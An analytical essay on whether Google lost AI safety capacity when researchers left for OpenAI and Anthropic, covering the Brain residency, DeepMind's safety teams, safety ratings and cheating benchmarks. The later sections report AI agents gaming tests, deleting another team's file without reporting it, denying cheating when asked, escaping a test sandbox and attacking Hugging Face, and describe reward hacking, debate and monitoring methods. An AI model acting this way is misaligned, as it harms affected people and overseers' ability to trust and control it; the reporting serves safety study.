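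Amodei left for OpenAI within weeks of the first class arriving, so he can hardly have trained them. Olah stayed until 2018 and worked with residents. He wrote a paper on generating images with the resident Augustus Odena, and *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) lists their *Distill* article on checkerboard patterns among the first class's publications. Justin Gilmer, another 2016 resident, handled the review of Olah's 2018 interpretability article.

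Later classes did more work relevant to the 2016 paper's problems. Google (2018) highlighted a method for safe exploration from the second class, in which a robot learns to do its task and, at the same time, to return to where it started. Before each action, it estimates whether it could still return afterwards, and if that looks too unlikely, it abandons the task and goes back. The robot only has to recognise actions it can't undo, so nobody has to list every danger in advance.

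Meckley describes a project from the third class on detecting inputs unlike a network's training data, the problem the 2016 paper called distributional shift. One approach is to train a model to estimate how probable an image x is, p(x), and to distrust images with low estimates. But a mostly black image can look probable merely because black backgrounds are common. The project therefore compared the estimate with that of a second model, p_b(x), which mainly captures backgrounds:

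score = ln p(x) − ln p_b(x)

Suppose the first model was trained on pictures of clothes. It gives a shirt ln p = −900 and a handwritten digit, which has more black around it, −600, so the digit looks more normal than the shirt. If the second model gives them −950 and −580, subtracting its values from the first model's gives scores of 50 for the shirt and −20 for the digit, so the digit now looks less familiar than the shirt.

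These projects show that residents could work on safety, but also that Google did not steer them towards it. The programme page quotes six residents from the 2017 class about their work. Jacob Buckman mentions resisting adversarial examples, and Sara Hooker mentions transparency, security and privacy. The other four describe work on medicine, computer vision, learning from unlabelled data and faster training.

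### Former residents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Calling the residency a pipeline for safety researchers would require evidence that a notable share of residents went to OpenAI or Anthropic, worked on safety there, and did so because of the programme. Amodei, Olah and Brown don't count, since none is known to have been a resident.

| Former resident | Class | Company | Work there | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
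| Melody Guan | 2016 | OpenAI | Led the paper "Deliberative Alignment" | Safety |
| Stanislav Fort | Unconfirmed | Anthropic | Claude, and research on the alignment team | Safety, at least in part |
| Azalia Mirhoseini | 2016 | Anthropic | Coauthor of *Constitutional AI* | Safety, at least in part |
| Daniel Freeman | 2018 or later | Anthropic | Probably interpretability | Probably safety |
| Barret Zoph | 2016 | OpenAI | Training ChatGPT | General model development |
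| Luke Metz | 2016 | OpenAI | Training ChatGPT | General model development |

The evidence varies in quality. Fort's own page lists his residency, his work on Claude and his position on Anthropic's alignment team, followed by jobs at Stability AI and Google DeepMind. The entries for Guan and Mirhoseini are based on the author lists of papers, and the entries for Zoph and Metz are based on the credits OpenAI published with ChatGPT.

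Freeman's case is the weakest. The Org's *Daniel Freeman*, a third-party profile, dates his move to Anthropic to November 2023 but does not say what he works on. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet's features that Anthropic published six months later, lists a C. Daniel Freeman as an author, very probably the same person.

Safety research is also hard to separate from general development. Zoph and Metz are not counted here as safety researchers because the main purpose of their work was to make a useful product. Someone could reasonably classify them differently, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with RLHF, which began as safety research. But counting everyone who has used RLHF as a safety researcher would include a large part of the industry.

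Four of the 27 residents from 2016 (15 percent) went to OpenAI or Anthropic, and two of those four (7 percent of the class) worked on safety. The six people in the table make up 2 or 3 percent of the first four classes, and the four who seem to have worked on safety make up no more than about 2 percent.

All these shares are minimums. Google has described where residents went only in general terms, and the 2016 class is the easiest to trace because Dean and Phillips marked 17 of its members in a list of papers. A full count would certainly be higher and might show that a notable share of residents joined the two companies. The evidence that the residency led to safety work there is weaker, because even among the known names from 2016, half did something else.

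### Whether the residency made the difference

Guan's career is the strongest evidence that the residency trained safety researchers. In a comment quoted by Metz and Liu, Guan called the residency a "first exposure to both deep learning and serious programming". Guan had planned to do a doctorate in statistics but chose computer science at Stanford instead, and might well never have worked on neural networks without the residency. Guan's "Deliberative Alignment", published in late 2024, trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers.

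However, Guan's concern about AI predated the residency. The Future of Life Institute's *Melody Guan*, a biography from Guan's time as a student at Harvard, mentions an interest in the ethics and social effects of AI. Guan then chaired the university's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken risks from AI seriously. The residency seems to have supplied the technical skills but not the motive to work on safety. The paper also came more than seven years after the residency ended, and Guan completed most of a doctorate in between.

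The others took similarly indirect routes. According to The Org, Freeman held several posts at Google between January 2018 and October 2023. Zoph, Metz and Mirhoseini stayed at Google for years after their residencies. By the time they left, they were experienced researchers whom OpenAI or Anthropic would have wanted anyway, and it is hard to say how much of their value came from the year of training rather than the years after it.

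At first, the residency mostly trained staff for Google. Many of the first class stayed on as full-time researchers and engineers, and most of the others went to doctoral programmes, including Collins, who went to Berkeley. Raffel had planned to take a temporary university post but joined Goodfellow's group at Google Brain to work on security and adversarial training, because he knew of no other laboratory that gave researchers as much freedom. Irpan was unsure about research after university, joined the residency to try it for one more year, and has been at Google ever since. Google's account of that first year is believable because OpenAI was still small in 2017 and Anthropic did not exist, although Google had little reason to advertise that its trainees were joining competitors.

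Selection also makes the residency's effect hard to judge. Google picked about one applicant in 80, and people chosen that selectively tend to do well afterwards whatever the programme teaches them. Collins had already planned to go to graduate school and put it off for a year to take the place. Collins says the residency helped with getting into Berkeley, but a career in AI research was likely anyway.

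### Other ways into safety research

Neither company needed the residency to find people from outside the field. Kaplan and McCandlish, for example, came from physics. According to O'Reilly, Emmanuel Ameisen was a machine learning engineer at Stripe before he joined Anthropic, where he trained Claude to be better at programming, then moved to the interpretability team and led the work on tracing a model's reasoning steps. Dan Mossing, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, was previously a neuroscientist, according to a MATS profile.

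Safety researchers also came from Google's regular staff. Beutel, a former senior manager at Google Research who had co-led a team on responsible machine learning, is a coauthor of "Deliberative Alignment", as is a former resident. Christopher Choquette Choo, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, had worked on privacy and security at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, according to his MATS profile. The table does not count him because the profile lists only a research scientist's post at Google, not a residency.

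Google's internships may have mattered as much as the residency. Google Brain had 46 interns and 27 residents in 2016, and more than 100 interns and 35 residents in 2017. Olah, who has had more influence on Anthropic's safety research than anyone in the table, first came to Google Brain as an intern.

OpenAI also built its own training programmes and tied them to hiring. The volunteer's guide describes the OpenAI Scholars programme of early 2019, which paid people from underrepresented groups $7,500 a month for three months and guaranteed them an interview for a permanent job. The later OpenAI Residency lasts six months and takes self-taught engineers as well as people from fields like mathematics and neuroscience, according to OpenAI's job posting. Residents who perform well are offered a permanent job as soon as they finish, according to OpenAI's programme page. These programmes were not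 specifically for safety research either, but Anthropic's Fellows Program, which the company announced in late 2024, pays outside researchers to spend several months on AI safety projects.

A programme that ends with a job offer from OpenAI will send a larger share of its members to OpenAI than one that ended with a job offer from Google. A fair comparison would require the number of people each programme took and the number who later worked on safety.

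Google could settle most of the question about its residency with a list of everyone it admitted and the jobs they held five and ten years later. The most useful addition would be the same data for applicants who reached the final interviews and narrowly missed a place. If 10 percent of residents went on to do safety research at OpenAI or Anthropic, and 9 percent of those applicants did, then the year at Google Brain made very little difference.

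## Whether the departures weakened Google's own safety research

Google Brain lost both leaders of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei in mid-2016 and Olah in 2018. It later worked on some of the paper's problems and neglected others. Meanwhile, DeepMind, which Google also owned, was building a safety team that had 30 to 50 members by 2024. The departures probably hurt particular lines of research at Google Brain, but there is little evidence that they reduced safety research at Google as a whole.

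### What Google Brain studied after 2016

Distributional shift seems to have received the most attention of the five problems. The residents' project on recognising unfamiliar images addressed it, as did a large 2019 study by researchers from Google Brain and DeepMind of how well networks judge their own reliability. A network that reports 90 percent confidence should be right about nine times in ten. The researchers blurred, rotated and otherwise corrupted test images by increasing amounts, and found that the networks' confidence generally fell too little as their accuracy dropped. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks worked best. A common correction did well on ordinary images but poorly on corrupted ones.

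Interpretability research also continued without Olah. Been Kim kept developing methods for testing which concepts a network uses, and in 2018 Kim, Goodfellow and others tested maps meant to show which pixels mattered to a network's decision. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, which should completely change a map that reflects what the network has learned. Some popular methods produced almost the same map as before, so their maps mostly showed edges in the photograph.

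Google Brain doesn't seem to have built comparable programmes on side effects, reward hacking or scalable oversight. The case that the departures did harm is fairly good here, because Amodei published on scalable oversight at OpenAI within a year of leaving. But these three problems mainly concern systems that act over many steps, which were DeepMind's speciality. Google Brain worked more on speech, photographs and translation, where unfamiliar inputs are a daily problem. It might have neglected the other three problems even if Amodei had stayed.

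Google Brain's most useful contribution to safety in its later years may have been unintended. In 2022 its researchers showed that large language models solve more problems when the prompt contains examples worked out step by step. They wanted better answers, but several laboratories now read a model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior.

### A contest to fool image classifiers

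Goodfellow returned to Google Brain in 2017, where adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, were a major subject. That year Tom Brown, Dandelion Mané and three colleagues designed a sticker that could be placed next to a banana to make an image classifier report a toaster.

Most research on the subject allowed an attacker only changes too small to notice. If δᵢ is the change in the brightness of pixel i, the usual rule was

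|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel

where ε might be 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers can easily check this rule, but real attackers need not follow it. Moving a black bicycle one pixel sideways against a white wall changes some pixels along its edges by 255, about 32 times the limit, although it still looks like the same bicycle. A classifier could pass every test within the limit and fail on the moved bicycle.

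*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) therefore dropped the limit and announced a contest. Defenders would submit programs that distinguished birds from bicycles and could decline to answer when unsure. Attackers could submit any image, provided that people agreed on what it showed, and would win if the program confidently gave the wrong answer. A small child could do the task, but the researchers called building such a classifier a "conspicuously open problem". They invited defenders to begin with a warm-up round of known attacks. Google does not appear to have announced a winner of the main contest.

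Most of the team soon scattered. Brown went back to OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. Catherine Olsson moved to Open Philanthropy and later to Anthropic, Goodfellow left for Apple in 2019, and Christiano was already at OpenAI. Nicholas Carlini continued to work on the subject at Google until 2025, when he too joined Anthropic. Three of the six authors have therefore worked at Anthropic, which makes this paper a better example than the 2016 one of Google Brain losing researchers. The losses were gradual, however, and Carlini's seven years at Google suggest that the research did not collapse when the others left.

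Researchers elsewhere also took up the problem. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) called it "relatively under-explored". *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) described the older rule as "somewhat contrived" and presented a way to train one network to produce realistic images that fool another. Training a classifier on adversarial examples, the usual defence, did not work against it. By 2021 the Chinese company Alibaba's TianChi platform was hosting a contest for the best attacks, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021).

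### DeepMind's early safety team

DeepMind had a safety group by about the end of 2016. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for the group, but could not establish when it began. Krakovna had welcomed Google Brain's paper in June 2016, and at DeepMind, Google's other laboratory, she worked on several of the problems it described. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg coauthored much of the group's early work.

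In 2017 the group published eight small grid-based test worlds. Each had a score that the learning program could see and a hidden one that measured what the designers wanted. The worlds covered at least four of the five problems from 2016. Two standard learning algorithms mostly did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one.

DeepMind also made progress on side effects, where the 2016 authors had struggled to define how much a robot has changed its surroundings. Krakovna, Legg and two colleagues proposed in 2018 that designers count lost possibilities instead of changes:

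penalty = (states reachable by standing still that are now out of reach) / (all states)

A room contains a box that can be on the left or the right and a vase that can be whole or broken, so it has four possible states. A robot that stands still could later bring about any of the four. Moving the box adds no penalty, because the robot can move it back. Breaking the vase makes the two states with a whole vase unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. The full method also accounts for how long it takes to reach each state. It needs a list of states, which is impossible to make for an office, though easy for a grid.

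Later that year Leike, Legg and four others published the agenda that AI Watch lists under DeepMind. They proposed training reward models on people's judgements, as in DeepMind's 2017 paper with OpenAI, and then using the resulting systems to help people judge harder tasks.

DeepMind also lost people, including Leike, who moved to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. He was arguably as important to DeepMind's early safety work as Amodei was to Google Brain's, but DeepMind's safety team kept growing after he left. A large enough group can survive the loss of a leader, but Google Brain's few safety researchers were less able to.

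### From two teams to 30 or more people

By May 2022 DeepMind had two safety teams. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022) described the Alignment Team as studying cases in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked largely on language models. For example, it used one model to write questions that provoke another into harmful answers. Both teams expected new staff to move to London.

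The AGI Safety and Alignment Team grew out of these two, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. Its leaders were Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, and Legg was the sponsoring executive. None of them wrote the 2016 paper.

The team's August 2024 summary, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reports that the team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent in the first part of 2024. In a comment below it, a member of the team wrote that any size "between 30 and 50" was defensible, depending on who is counted. The two increases combine to about 90 percent, so the team would have had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023. Over the next 20 months, it added more people than the total number of safety researchers Google Brain is known to have lost to OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures exclude people who made Google's current models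 safer in ordinary use, for example by training them to refuse dangerous requests.

Headcount measures effort rather than quality, and Google's organisation has since changed. In August 2026 Google concentrated its AI leadership in California, and Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became chairman, a strategic role, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Some London staff left. Later that month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. This appears to be a different group from Shah's. The move could weaken safety at Google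 more than any single resignation, and it has no evident connection to Amodei or Olah.

### What the team published in 2025 and 2026

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, listed their team's work on control of AI agents, interpretability, oversight, evaluation and the theory of agents. They also counted more than 70 pieces of outside research that the team had advised on in two years. They had an incentive to present this work favorably, but most of the papers are public, so readers can check them.

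Reward hacking is one of two 2016 problems that are prominent in this work. For example, an AI agent might write tests for a program, then write the program, and earn its reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with whatever reward it leads to later, so the agent can learn to write tests that anything would pass. DeepMind's method, MONA, trains each step only on an overseer's judgment of it at the time.

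| First step | Overseer's rating of the tests | Later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding tests | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Empty tests | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With these invented numbers, ordinary training favours the empty tests, while MONA favours the demanding ones. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, because the agent gains nothing from setting it up. But the method is limited by how well the overseer can predict which steps will be useful.

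The other is scalable oversight, which the team calls amplified oversight. The team's work in this area is mostly on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides between them. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into, say, 1,000 steps, with an error in one of them, even if neither debater knows which. An opponent who has to pick one step to challenge will probably pick a sound one.

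In the newer version, the opponent instead gives a probability for every step. If the steps are independent and each gets 99.9 percent, a 1,000-step argument has a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so the opponent can doubt the conclusion without finding the mistake. The dishonest debater then has to name a step whose probability is too low, which is very hard if they have hidden the flaw even from themselves. This result is theoretical, and the team had not yet published most of its experiments on debate.

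The team's interpretability research has moved closer to Google's products. It worked on sparse autoencoders until 2024 but got mostly negative results when it tried to use them for practical tasks. It now helps Google run probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag likely misuse. In its simplest form a probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is the set of activations and w and b are numbers learned from examples. Been Kim's concept activation vectors also came from a simple classifier fitted to activations, so Google Brain was using very similar mathematics in 2017. That doesn't show that the current team took the idea from Kim, since Montreal researchers had described probes in 2016.

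Shah and Farquhar list the work on chains of thought among the team's three highlights and call it "a big deal". Other researchers had found that models' written reasoning often omits the real reasons for their answers. The team argued that this happens mostly on easy tasks, and that on hard ones a model needs to write its reasoning down, so a monitor can find the relevant steps there. The team's experiments supported this, and Shah and Farquhar think the work helped persuade other companies to keep such reasoning readable.

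### Researchers who moved to Google

DeepMind also recruited from OpenAI and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving had worked at Google Brain before joining OpenAI, where he, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. He then moved to DeepMind, and by 2022 he was writing its recruitment notice with Shah. Irving, who had left Google and come back, therefore helped bring debate to DeepMind, where it takes up most of the oversight team's effort. He left again in 2024 for the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

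Neel Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic on its framework for transformers, and joined DeepMind in 2023 to lead its research on interpreting language models. His case can support either view. Google had to hire someone trained by a person it had lost, which suggests that it lacked such expertise. But by hiring him, it regained some of that expertise about five years after Olah left.

Nanda's group was fairly small. *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring* advertised a new subteam, expected to start with two people, that would apply interpretability to practical problems.

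Too few moves are known in either direction for a net count to be meaningful. It would also treat Irving's return as cancelling out Olah's departure, although the two worked on different subjects.

### The dismissals from the ethical AI team

Google had a much more public dispute with its researchers in 2020 and 2021. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led its ethical AI team, which studied bias and other harms to people from systems already in use. In late 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and others wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Google's managers wanted the paper withdrawn or the names of Google employees removed.

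Gebru set conditions for staying at the company. In December Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, defended the decision and told staff that the paper had not met the company's standard for publication. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she had searched her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company accused her of moving confidential files out of its systems. Samy Bengio, a senior Google Brain manager who had supervised the team, resigned that April.

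These departures weakened a kind of safety research at Google, but they had nothing to do with recruiting by OpenAI or Anthropic. The research was also on a different subject, fairness, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had excluded from its scope. Combining the two losses would overstate how much safety research Google lost to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The dispute does matter for judging what Amodei and Olah could have done at Google. In 2016 they thanked the Brain team for encouraging them to publish a safety paper that used a hypothetical cleaning robot as its example. In 2020 Google tried to stop a paper about the risks of large language models, which it was about to sell. Researchers who had stayed to study those risks might have met the same resistance.

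### Independent safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks Google DeepMind third of nine companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The overall score is an average of their judgements on the US grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. The last column below converts the letter grades to points.

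| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | 0.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | 0.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | 0.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | 1.3 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | 0.6 |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 |

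Google DeepMind trails the companies that gained the former Google researchers most in governance, which covers matters such as company structure and whistleblower protection. Amodei and Olah could not have turned Google into a public benefit corporation by staying. Technical safety research is one of the 37 indicators and belongs to existential safety, where Google DeepMind trails by only a third of a grade. The other companies' overall lead is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Google lost something important when the researchers left.

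The reviewers' main complaint about Google DeepMind was also about authority. The company's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two internal review councils, one led by Legg, but the reviewers could not tell which body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

The rankings also change too quickly to reflect events of 2016 or 2018. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported that the two companies had changed places in July 2025. That December, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic the best score in every area. Seven months later, OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic in risk assessment but received a lower overall grade than before.

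The index is independent of the companies, but the field is small. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has long worked at DeepMind. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, coauthored DeepMind's 2018 safety agenda. Neither connection appears to have led to a high grade for Google DeepMind.

### How often the models cheat

Cheating rates measure what models do rather than what companies publish. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking. AI agents do ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

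OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0 percent of runs, for Neon, and 19.5 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

Each scenario counts for 4 percent of the score, so a model that cheated in every run of one scenario and nowhere else would score 4 percent. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If a scenario has five runs, cheating in one of them would give a score of 0.8 percent. The difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon is therefore about the weight of one scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

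Cheating rates also differ more between models from the same company than between the companies' best models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent, also more often than Neon. Google had the same history of departures when it trained both models, so something more recent must explain most of the improvement, probably changes in training.

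Other tests produce a different ranking. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the British institute found that all five leading models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test system and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Four and a half months later, OpenAI had the best score on Gray Swan's test.

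Gray Swan pays for its public tests and publishes the data, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a reason for other groups to repeat the test, although others can check the results for individual models.

Even perfectly accurate scores could not show how the departures of 2016 and 2018 affected Google's safety research. The three companies differ in their training methods, deadlines and products as well as in whom they hired ten years ago, and three companies are far too few to separate the effects of these differences. They also learn from one another. If Olah's research at Anthropic gave Google a useful safety method, his departure would help Google's score, even though his career record would show it as a loss for Google.

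### What might have happened if they had stayed

In principle, Amodei could have pursued both human feedback and scaling at Google. Google had the transformer a year before OpenAI built its first GPT model, and it had far more computers. Half of the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences worked at DeepMind. But OpenAI later gave Amodei more than half of its computing power for GPT-3, which no research leader at Google could have expected while search, advertising and dozens of other projects needed the same machines.

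Olah could have done the circuits research at Google, since it used the same image network he had studied there. His later work on language models needed a team, though, and he, his manager and Dean had all agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place to build one. If he had stayed anyway, he would probably have written more good papers with a few colleagues rather than built an interpretability group as large as Anthropic's.

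Google may have been one or two years behind Anthropic in mechanistic interpretability, judging by the gap between Anthropic publishing its framework for transformers in December 2021 and Nanda joining DeepMind in 2023. It then caught up quickly because Anthropic had published its results. Anthropic's main paper on dictionary learning appeared in October 2023. By April 2024 DeepMind had published an improved version of the method and tested it on a model with more than a billion weights, which its team believed nobody had done in public before.

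The departures may even have helped Google's safety work. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them, dates from 2024, the year after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy and OpenAI published its equivalent. The team's summary from 2024 compares the framework with both. Google might have written such a policy without competitors to copy, but it would have had less reason to. But the same competition pushes all three companies to release models sooner, and the index's reviewers found that all three had weakened their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous.

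According to Wiblin's summary of a December 2025 interview, Shah thinks putting safety methods into practice amid a company's competing demands is harder than working out which ones to use. If he is right, Google's biggest loss may have been someone senior enough to win arguments about adopting those methods, rather than research. Amodei had that seniority at OpenAI by 2020, but he left because he thought he was losing too many of these arguments.

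Counting Google's safety papers before and after each departure would be a start, but the whole field was growing, so an increase alone would prove little. Suppose Google Brain published 10 interpretability papers in 2017 and 12 in 2020, while similar groups that kept their leaders went from 10 to 20. Google Brain's output would have risen but still been eight papers below what the comparison suggests. The groups compared would also need to be similar in age and size, since young groups tend to grow fastest.

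Google's internal records could help answer more of the question by showing how many people worked on safety at Google Brain each year, which of their requests for staff and computing power managers refused, and whether anyone took over the projects that Amodei and Olah left. If Olah gave Dean a written plan for an interpretability group, it would be especially useful to know how many people he asked for and how many Google was prepared to hire.
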